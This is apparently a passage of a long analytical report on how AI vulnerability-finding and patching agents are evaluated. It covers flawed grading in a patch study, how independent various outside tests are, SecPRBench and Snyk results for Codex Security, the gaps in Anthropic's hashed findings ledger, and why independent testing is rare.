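The researchers had expected a success rate above 67%. The models succeeded 31% of the time when given only correct information about the flaw and its fix, and 15% of the time when given wrong information. More than a third of the patches in the top two rows were fragile, because they blocked the known attack without removing the dangerous code behind it. In Spring AI, for instance, the models often escaped certain characters in the user's input, marking them so that the program would treat them as ordinary text. A better fix would have replaced the component that could run the input as code.

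### Problems with the grading

The same two models graded the patches, each scoring its own and the other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password* (2026) points out that, by the paper's own account, the automatic grades matched human reviewers' only 65.9% of the time. The graders also treated the official fixes as correct, but the Linux fix contained an off-by-one error that the maintainers corrected in their next commit. According to flyingpenguin, 248 of the models' patches repeated the error and the graders caught only 24 of them. Counting the other 224 would raise the share of patches that added a flaw from 4.5% to about 8%.

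flyingpenguin calls the study disinformation, but the specific errors it describes mostly made the models look better than they were. In Chrome, for example, the graders passed many patches that had only moved the flaw somewhere else. These errors are a reason to distrust the exact figure of 26%, but they don't suggest that the true rate was much higher. And 1Password released all the patches and its testing software, so critics can regrade them.

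flyingpenguin's better objection is that the study has no human comparison. The Linux maintainers' own first fix was faulty, so even experts may not meet the study's standard on the first try. This also shows why a merge doesn't guarantee that a patch is correct.

Trail of Bits argues that 1Password's benchmark misrepresents AI patching, and has published its own data on patches by people and agents. Trail of Bits has an interest in the outcome, since it runs Patch the Planet with OpenAI and 1Password's study criticises two of the programme's patches. 1Password acknowledges feedback that its restrictions may have held the models back. Anthropic told 1Password that patches should be verified by running them rather than by inspecting them, and that experts should make the final decision.

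### How far six hard cases generalise

The study's 6,080 graded patches cover only six vulnerabilities, and success rates varied considerably between them. A thousand more attempts on the same Linux flaw would reveal little about the models' success on a different flaw. Replacing a vulnerability that the models never fixed with one they fixed 60% of the time would have raised the average success rate by ten percentage points.

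The researchers also deliberately chose difficult cases. Team Atlanta's 63 crashes came from 24 projects and weren't meant to be unusually hard to fix. Its agents received an input that caused each crash and could try again after a failed check, up to three attempts in total. The best set-up fixed about 71% of the flaws correctly and the worst about 57%, even though the models were older than those in 1Password's study. However, the flaws were synthetic, and each set-up ran only once.

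The two studies' results are compatible, because models can be good at routine fixes and still fail at complicated ones. Letting an agent patch a simple memory error is less risky than letting it redesign part of the Linux kernel. But even in Team Atlanta's best setup, about 20% of the patches that passed every automatic check were wrong.

Neither study measures how often merged patches fail, because no maintainer had decided whether to accept the patches tested. The 26% is therefore not a reliable estimate for CodeMender's 72 fixes, which Google's researchers and the projects' maintainers had both reviewed, or for Anthropic's 629, many of which maintainers may have written themselves. The AI developers could measure the failure rate by rerunning the original attacks, and variations on them, against merged patches at least six months old and counting how many patches needed a second fix.

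## Independent evaluation and why there is little of it

AI developers produced most of the headline figures for vulnerability-hunting agents themselves. Outsiders have checked some of them, but a check can be independent in one way and not in another. Four questions help to tell them apart:

- Who chose what to test?
- Who ran the test?
- Who paid for it?
- Who could have stopped the results from coming out?

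OpenAI built the test behind Aardvark's 92% score, ran it, paid for it and decided to publish the result. CyberGym scores are somewhat more independent because university researchers built the test, but developers usually run it on their own models, pay for the runs and decide whether to publish the results. A developer whose new model did badly could quote a different benchmark instead.

The table applies the questions to the main kinds of outside check, roughly from the least independent to the most.

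| Check | Who chose what to test | Who ran it | Who paid | Who could stop publication |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Triage firms' reviews | Anthropic | Six outside firms | Anthropic | Anthropic, which publishes the totals |
| Tests by rival vendors | The rival | The rival | The rival | The rival |
| VulnCheck's counts | VulnCheck, from public data | VulnCheck | VulnCheck | VulnCheck |
| Maintainers' verdicts | The developer, by sending reports | Maintainers | Mostly maintainers, with their time | Nobody, once the flaw is public |
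| Government tests | A government institute | The institute | Taxpayers | The institute, or a developer that withholds early access |
| University tests | Researchers | Researchers | Research funders | The researchers |

A tester's independence, or lack of it, doesn't determine whether a result is correct. Questions about independence mainly help readers judge how much to worry about unpublished results.

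### Outside checks on the findings

Anthropic's triage firms have checked thousands of findings. They have reputations to protect, and they lowered many of Claude's severity ratings, so they don't approve everything they see. But Anthropic engages the firms, decides which findings they review and publishes only their combined results, so readers can't tell whether some firms confirmed a much smaller share of findings than others. Trail of Bits has a similar relationship with OpenAI, since it counts the patches from a programme that OpenAI funds.

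Maintainers have less reason to overstate an agent's performance, because bad reports waste their time. curl's maintainers, for example, publicly rejected most of the vulnerabilities that OSS Scanner reported. Maintainers' verdicts are good evidence about precision, but they don't show how many flaws an agent missed, because maintainers see only what it reports.

VulnCheck chooses its own methods and doesn't need Anthropic's permission to publish, but it sells vulnerability data. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared VulnCheck's November article with Anthropic's dashboard and found that the individual numbers were correct but some of the interpretation wasn't. For instance, VulnCheck had counted 217 fixes where the dashboard listed 629. Cornelißen also noted that the article ends with an advertisement for VulnCheck's products, which might explain its sharp tone. But Cornelißen has a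 competing interest too, as the operator of a small AI-assisted vulnerability search that reports 120 findings, 80% of them fixed. That percentage needs independent checking as much as Anthropic's figures do.

As Cornelißen points out, outsiders also can't count the flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find with Mythos in their own software and fix quietly.

### Governments test models

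The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are better placed than most outsiders to test these systems because they don't sell security products and can sometimes test a model before its release. OpenAI mentions working with CAISI on such tests of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but its announcement doesn't include any of the results.

Much of the institutes' published work on cybersecurity measures how dangerous a model could be if an attacker used it. AISI uses cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model has to carry out a series of attacks without human help. AISI described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attacks, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* noted that the simulated network had no active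 defences.

CAISI included ExploitBench in its assessment of the model Kimi K3. Because that benchmark starts from known flaws, it doesn't measure whether the model could have found them. CAISI also switched off the safeguards on closed US models to measure the most they could do, so the public versions might refuse some of the same tasks.

These tests can still fill gaps. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, the model's developer had published no cyber results. CAISI found it about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and published the scores with error bars, which developers often leave out.

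Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* reported on 50 models tested by Forescout, a private security firm. All the models Forescout tested in 2026 completed its vulnerability research tasks. A year earlier, 55% had failed the basic ones.

But a model is only one part of a vulnerability-hunting agent. The developer also decides which files the model reads, whether it can run the code and which suspected vulnerabilities it should report, so testing GPT-5.5 doesn't measure how well Codex Security works. AISI may eventually narrow this gap, since it plans to track how well AI-assisted vulnerability discovery works on real systems.

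### Tests of the agents by rivals

The code-scanner vendor Snyk has published one of the few outside tests of the agents themselves. In *How Deterministic SAST and AI Security Agents Divide the Work*, Tal, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested Codex Security, Claude Code's security review command and Snyk's own scanner on 20 web applications with 108 flaws. Some of the applications were deliberately insecure demonstrations, and others contained flaws that the researchers had used AI models to plant. The researchers wrote and checked an exploit for each of the 108 flaws.

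The test illustrates why the software around a model matters. Claude Code's security review instructions exclude one type of flaw and tell the model to report two others only when it is extremely confident. Of the 20 flaws of these three types on the list, Claude Opus 5 matched 9 under the standard instructions and 16 when Tal and colleagues replaced those instructions with a general audit prompt. A customer who knew only how well Opus 5 could find flaws would have expected too much from the product.

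Codex Security did poorly under Snyk's main rule, which required a report to place both the start and the end of most attacks within two lines of the right code. But its score with GPT-5.6 Sol depended almost entirely on that rule:

| What a report had to match | Flaws found, out of 108 | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The type of flaw and the exact lines | 2 | 2% |
| The type and lines within two of the right ones | 34 | 31% |
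| The type and lines within ten of the right ones | 71 | 66% |
| The type and the right files | 80 | 74% |
| The type alone | 88 | 81% |

The agent often pointed to the top of a function when the dangerous line was further down, typically by about six lines. Tal and colleagues argue that developers need the exact line to act on a report. The exact line matters for software that processes reports automatically, but a person who opened the right function would probably see the problem. The 31% therefore seems too low as an estimate of the share of flaws Codex Security noticed. The 81% is too high, because the agent could get credit for a different flaw of the same type.

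Snyk chose the test, ran it, paid for it and employed every author. Its scanner found the most flaws, 89, but Claude Code with Opus 5 found 85, and the test was too small to show which was better. The researchers disclosed possible biases in both directions. They used Snyk's names for types of flaw, and with each model, Codex Security gave 49 to 77 of its findings labels that matched none of the scored types. In the other direction, the models used to plant flaws included the same GPT-5.6 models that later searched for them.

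They also published the test and all its results, including some that didn't favour Snyk. AI agents found at least seven real flaws that were missing from both the answer key and the Snyk scanner's reports, and Codex Security found all seven.

Academic tests can have a similar conflict of interest. Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *CODE-AUGUR*, compared their bug-finding agent with Claude Code and with Atlantis, the winner of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. Their agent found 34% to 370% more bugs, depending on the comparison. Researchers know how to get the best from a system they built, and they have less reason to spend weeks tuning a competitor's. Claude Code is also a general coding agent, so the comparison doesn't show how Anthropic's dedicated security scanner would have done.

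### A test on 265 changes that introduced flaws

The most informative university test of these products came out in October 2026. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SecPRBench, which tests whether an agent can spot a flaw when a programmer introduces it. The researchers, at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, chose the tasks and ran the agents themselves.

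They built the test like this:

1. They collected public records of flaws in nine projects written in C, C++ or Rust, including Firefox, OpenSSL and V8. Developers had fixed all of these flaws between January 2025 and June 2026.
2. An AI agent traced each flaw back through the project's history to the change that had introduced it.
3. For each change, they made a second version that included the later repair.
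4. Where they could, they ran the same attack on the code before the change, after the change and after the repair. The attack should have worked only on the middle version. Automatic checks settled 217 cases, and people settled the other 48.
5. They gave the reviewing agent the change, the programmer's note about it and the rest of the code, but no description of the flaw, project history or internet access.

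In seven of the 265 cases, the change was a failed attempt to repair an existing flaw; in the rest, it introduced a new one. Using real changes avoids the difficulty of planting realistic flaws. Running the attacks gives better evidence than an advisory alone that the answer key has the flaw's location right.

An agent got credit only if it explained the cause of the flaw. In one case from Wasmtime, a program for running code in isolation, a programmer had changed how one function numbered its tables. Another part of the code still used the old numbering, so the function could access the wrong table. An agent that gave only a vague warning about the table's limits got no credit.

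Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models being tested, also judged the explanations. The researchers checked for bias by comparing its verdicts with those of an older judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the two agreed on 96.9% of the reports that contained at least one finding. Replacing the older judge with Opus 5.5 changed seven verdicts on Opus's own reports, four in its favour and three against. OpenAI's GPT-6 sol was credited with finding eight more flaws overall after the switch, so there is little sign that an Anthropic judge put OpenAI at a disadvantage.

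| Agent | Flaws found, out of 265 | Recall | Reviews with no findings | Average cost per review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.6 | 207 | 78.1% | 5 | $3.20 |
| GPT-6 sol | 202 | 76.2% | 14 | $0.60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 196 | 74.0% | 6 | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 148 | 55.8% | 41 | $0.74 |
| GPT-5.6 sol with Codex Security | 126 | 47.5% | 72 | $3.74 |

The last two rows are the most useful for judging OpenAI's Codex Security plugin, because both use GPT-5.6 sol at the same level of effort. With the plugin, the model found 22 fewer flaws at about five times the cost. It found nine flaws that it had missed without the plugin, but missed 31 that it had found on its own. In 21 of those 31 cases, it reported nothing.

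Yang and colleagues ran each agent only once on each change. That is enough to compare the two set-ups, because if they were equally good, their 40 disagreements would be very unlikely to split as unevenly as 31 to 9. But a single run can't show how many flaws Codex Security would find in five attempts. Some of its 72 empty reviews might have contained a finding on another run.

The plugin may have missed more flaws because it is more cautious. It made about 1.2 reports per change, compared with 1.7 for the model alone. By those averages, roughly 40% of the plugin's reports identified the flaw in the answer key, compared with about 33% of the model's. True precision could be higher for both, since some of the other reports may describe real flaws that nobody had listed. The figures are consistent with a tool that gives up some recall to avoid sending developers weak suspicions, which is a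 reasonable choice for a tool that reviews every change.

Anthropic's open-source security harness, called Defending Code in the paper, instead raised recall. With Opus 5.5, it found 81.5% of the flaws in the 260 cases it completed, compared with 73.8% for the model alone. It also made more than three times as many reports, and its median cost was about ten times as high. Because one security product lowered its model's recall by eight points and another raised it by eight, a score for the model alone is a poor substitute for a test of the agent.

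### What happened on the fixed code

Yang and colleagues also gave the agents the repaired version of every change. Codex Security made fewer reports on these versions, about 0.9 per change, but still reported something in 54% of them. For GPT-5.6 sol without the plugin, the average fell from 1.7 to 1.2 reports per change, and it reported something in 60% of the repaired versions.

The judge credited an agent with finding the original flaw only when its report described the flaw and the flaw was still in the code. The judge credited no agent on repaired code, but this doesn't show that the false positive rate was zero, because even an agent that repeated its old report word for word should have received no credit. Yang and colleagues explain this clearly and don't claim to have measured false positives.

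A better test would measure only whether the agent still reported the old flaw. Someone could run it on the existing reports, which the researchers have published. The remaining reports would need a different check, because the repaired code may contain other flaws.

### Why 47.5% doesn't refute 92%

At first sight, the 47.5% looks like a disaster for OpenAI's 92%. But the two tests differ in nearly every respect that matters:

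- **Model.** OpenAI announced the 92% in October 2025 for an agent running on GPT-5. Yang and colleagues used GPT-5.6 sol.
- **Task.** OpenAI tested whole repositories that contained known and seeded flaws. The agents in SecPRBench reviewed one real change at a time.
- **Scan mode.** Yang and colleagues told Codex Security not to run long builds or tests, and stopped it from delegating work to other agents. It could therefore do less to confirm its suspicions than OpenAI's full service might.
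- **Matching rule.** SecPRBench required an explanation of the cause, and OpenAI hasn't published its rule. If any finding in the right file had counted, Codex Security's score would have risen to about 68%.

The flaws may also have been harder to find. At 92% recall, Codex Security would have found about 244 of the 265, whereas the eight models that Yang and colleagues tested without a security product found only 242 combined.

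The difference in models doesn't help OpenAI's case much, since one would expect a newer model to do better. The difference in task matters more, but it also limits what customers can conclude from the 92%. OpenAI sells Codex Security partly as a way to check each new commit, and SecPRBench resembles that job more closely than searching a prepared repository does. A team that maintains a large C or C++ program would do better to plan around something like the 47.5%, at least until somebody repeats the test with a newer model.

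Snyk's test is closer to OpenAI's because Codex Security scanned whole repositories, many of them with planted flaws. Codex Security's recall with GPT-5.6 Sol still reached only 81% under the most generous rule. This doesn't refute OpenAI's 92% either, because Snyk ran the standard scan once and didn't run the slower, deeper one. But both tests produced lower figures than OpenAI's.

### How Anthropic's ledger works

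Anthropic has done more than the other developers to let outsiders check its individual findings. Anthropic (2026) explains how its public ledger works:

1. Anthropic writes a document about each finding. It includes the project, the version and location of the faulty code, a description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the severity ratings so far.
2. It puts the document into a fixed format, with its fields in a set order and no spare spaces, so that the same contents always give the same digest.
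3. It runs the document through a hash function called SHA-3-512, which produces a digest of 128 characters. The digest goes into the ledger with a date.
4. After reporting the flaw to the maintainers, Anthropic adds the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery to the ledger entry.
5. When the disclosure window closes, Anthropic names the project and releases the document. Anyone can then compute the digest again and compare it with the one in the ledger.

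A corrected finding gets a new digest, and the old entry stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn. Anthropic therefore couldn't, for example, quietly change Claude's "critical" rating to "low" after a maintainer complained.

Neither a matching digest nor a ledger entry is evidence that a flaw is real. Poireault described the 5,276 ledger entries left after removing duplicates and withdrawals as validated vulnerabilities, but Anthropic had sent thousands of its reports to maintainers without an outside check.

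The ledger also doesn't show that the list is complete, since most of Anthropic's candidates have no entry. Outsiders can count the findings that Anthropic withdraws before revealing them, but they can't learn what the agent got wrong.

Readers also have to place some trust in the commitment dates. Anthropic takes them from its own records and warns that they can be earlier than the day it computed the digest or added it to the ledger. To prove that a digest existed on a particular day, a reader needs a copy that somebody else saved. Alan Coopersmith, who works at Oracle, wrote on a public mailing list on 23 May that Anthropic had listed 1,611 entries. His post is useful outside evidence of the ledger's size, but it doesn't include the digests.

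### Gaps in the ledger, and corrections

Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher, has checked the ledger several times since it went online. In June, Garrity noticed that it left out CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had used to publicise Mythos. Anthropic had not disclosed ten findings that were past the 90-day deadline, and the ledger hadn't changed in nearly three weeks. Its first update came in late August, about three months after the launch.

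Anthropic revealed many findings at once in that update, so the reveal dates didn't match the days when the public could first read them. Garrity also found in September that Anthropic's separate lists of identifiers were inconsistent with the main ledger, and suspected that Anthropic had used AI to maintain the ledger without enough human review.

Anthropic has since fixed some of these problems:

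| Problem | When Garrity reported it | Position on 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-4747 was missing | June | Anthropic lists it |
| The Ghost flaw had no CVE number in the ledger | June | Anthropic lists it as CVE-2026-26980 |
| No updates after the launch | June | Anthropic has made updates in August, October and November |
| The CVE list had 70 entries, but the main ledger had 82 | September | The CVE list has 95 |
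| The GHSA list had 49 entries, but the main ledger had 77 | September | The GHSA list has 63, still fewer than 77 |
| The ledger didn't explain its severity ratings | June and September | The documents have no field for the CVSS answers behind a rating |

The GHSA gap may be smaller than it looks if Garrity counted some identifiers more than once, since several findings can share one.

The Ghost flaw's identifier also changed. In June, Garrity found the flaw listed under ANT-2026-H5T8XKWR, but Anthropic's November list has the flaw's CVE under ANT-2026-69D8H6RP. Perhaps Anthropic had recorded the flaw twice and kept one entry. That would be harmless, but anyone tracking findings by identifier would need to know about it.

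In November, VulnCheck reported another apparent bug, which made too many findings appear as "disclosed" in the ledger. VulnCheck adjusted its own chart but didn't publish the size of the error.

None of these problems suggests that Anthropic invented findings. If anything, the missing entries made its record look worse, because the FreeBSD and Ghost flaws are among its most impressive findings. The problems do show that a matching digest confirms only that the document behind it has not changed. The totals, dates and lists on the same website depend on ordinary record-keeping, and outsiders found mistakes in them because Anthropic had published enough to check.

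### Why outsiders test these agents so rarely

Restricted access is the most obvious explanation. Davison (2026) reported in *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* that the few organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used it to scan their own code. Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that in October Anthropic combined its access programmes into three tiers. No outsider seems to have published a recall test of Big Sleep or CodeMender, and Google's limits on access are probably the main reason.

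Limited access explains less of the shortage of independent tests for Codex Security, since Snyk and the Illinois researchers both tested it and thousands of other organisations presumably could. Some contracts forbid customers to publish test results, but two teams have published unflattering results for Codex Security, so any such terms haven't stopped everyone. Developers could remove the doubt by stating that customers may publish their tests.

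Private code is a harder barrier. Testing an agent on customers' code would best show how it performs for them, but few companies want strangers to read their code or publish a list of its flaws. The same applies to AI developers. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a total that nobody outside Anthropic can check, because the issues were in the company's own systems.

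Embargoes mostly delay outside checks, because outsiders can't examine a finding's details until the disclosure window closes. The wait should get shorter for some findings, since EconoTimes reported that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical flaws from January 2027.

Running a test is cheap enough that a university or a security firm could easily afford it. Yang and colleagues spent about $1,000, or $3.74 per review, on Codex Security's pass over the 265 flawed changes, so five passes would have cost about $5,000. Tal and colleagues recorded $1,594 in model costs for their main test, nearly half of it for Codex Security with its most expensive model.

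People's time costs much more. Yang and colleagues reduced over 7,000 records, many of them overlapping, to 265 cases. To measure precision, someone also has to read every report and decide whether it is right. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the same bottleneck, but an academic team wouldn't need to review thousands of reports. Codex Security made only about 320 reports on the flawed changes in SecPRBench, and a few experts could check those reports within weeks.

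By the time independent evaluators finish testing a model, it might be out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford that models now exhaust tests within months, even tests designed to last for years. On SecPRBench, GPT-6 sol found 58 flaws that GPT-5.6 sol had missed, and missed only four that the older model had found. The figure for Codex Security with the older model may therefore already be too low for customers who have upgraded. This discourages researchers, who may spend months on a test only for the developer to reply that the product has changed.

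Incentives probably matter as much as any of these obstacles. A rival vendor can justify the cost of a test as marketing, which helps explain why Snyk has published two tests. Customers usually want to know whether a tool works on their own code and have little reason to publish the answer. Governments have concentrated on the danger from attackers. University researchers get more credit for building a new agent or benchmark than for retesting the same product every three months.

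### What developers could reveal without helping attackers

Developers have a strong security reason to restrict access to their best models, because an agent that finds flaws for a maintainer could find them just as well for a criminal. OpenAI gives its more permissive cyber model only to defenders whose identity and work it has verified, and monitors how they use it. Without that verification, some attackers would surely pose as researchers to get the model.

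The case for withholding details of unfixed flaws is just as strong. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complained that Anthropic refused to release details and expected the public to trust it, although Anthropic had put its ledger online by then. The complaint goes too far if it covers unfixed flaws, but it is much stronger for overall numbers, which rarely help an attacker.

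Different disclosures carry different risks:

| Possible disclosure | Likely cost to security |
| --- | --- |
| The model, scan mode and number of runs behind each figure | None |
| The number of reports that maintainers rejected | None |
| Each triage firm's confirmation rate | None |
| Whether triage firms may publish their own results | None |
| Recall for each broad type of flaw | Small, since attackers could concentrate on the types the agent misses |
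| The number of unfixed flaws in a named project | Moderate, since attackers would know where to look |
| Details of an unfixed flaw | High |

Recall by type of flaw is the only measure for which the decision to publish is difficult. But Yang and colleagues have already published such figures for Codex Security, which found 61% of the memory errors in their test and 34% of the logic errors. Defenders can use these figures too, for instance by asking people to concentrate on logic errors.

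Developers could also let outsiders test an agent without giving them access to it. A university could plant flaws in a set of private programs, publish a hash commitment to the answer key and send the programs to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The developer would run its normal product once and return every report, and the university would grade the reports and publish the results whatever they were. No attacker would gain access to a model or learn about a flaw in real software. The university would have to trust the developer not to run the agent several times and return the best attempt, but an observer or a complete log of the run could largely prevent this. The university would also need new programs for the next test, because the developer would have seen the old ones.
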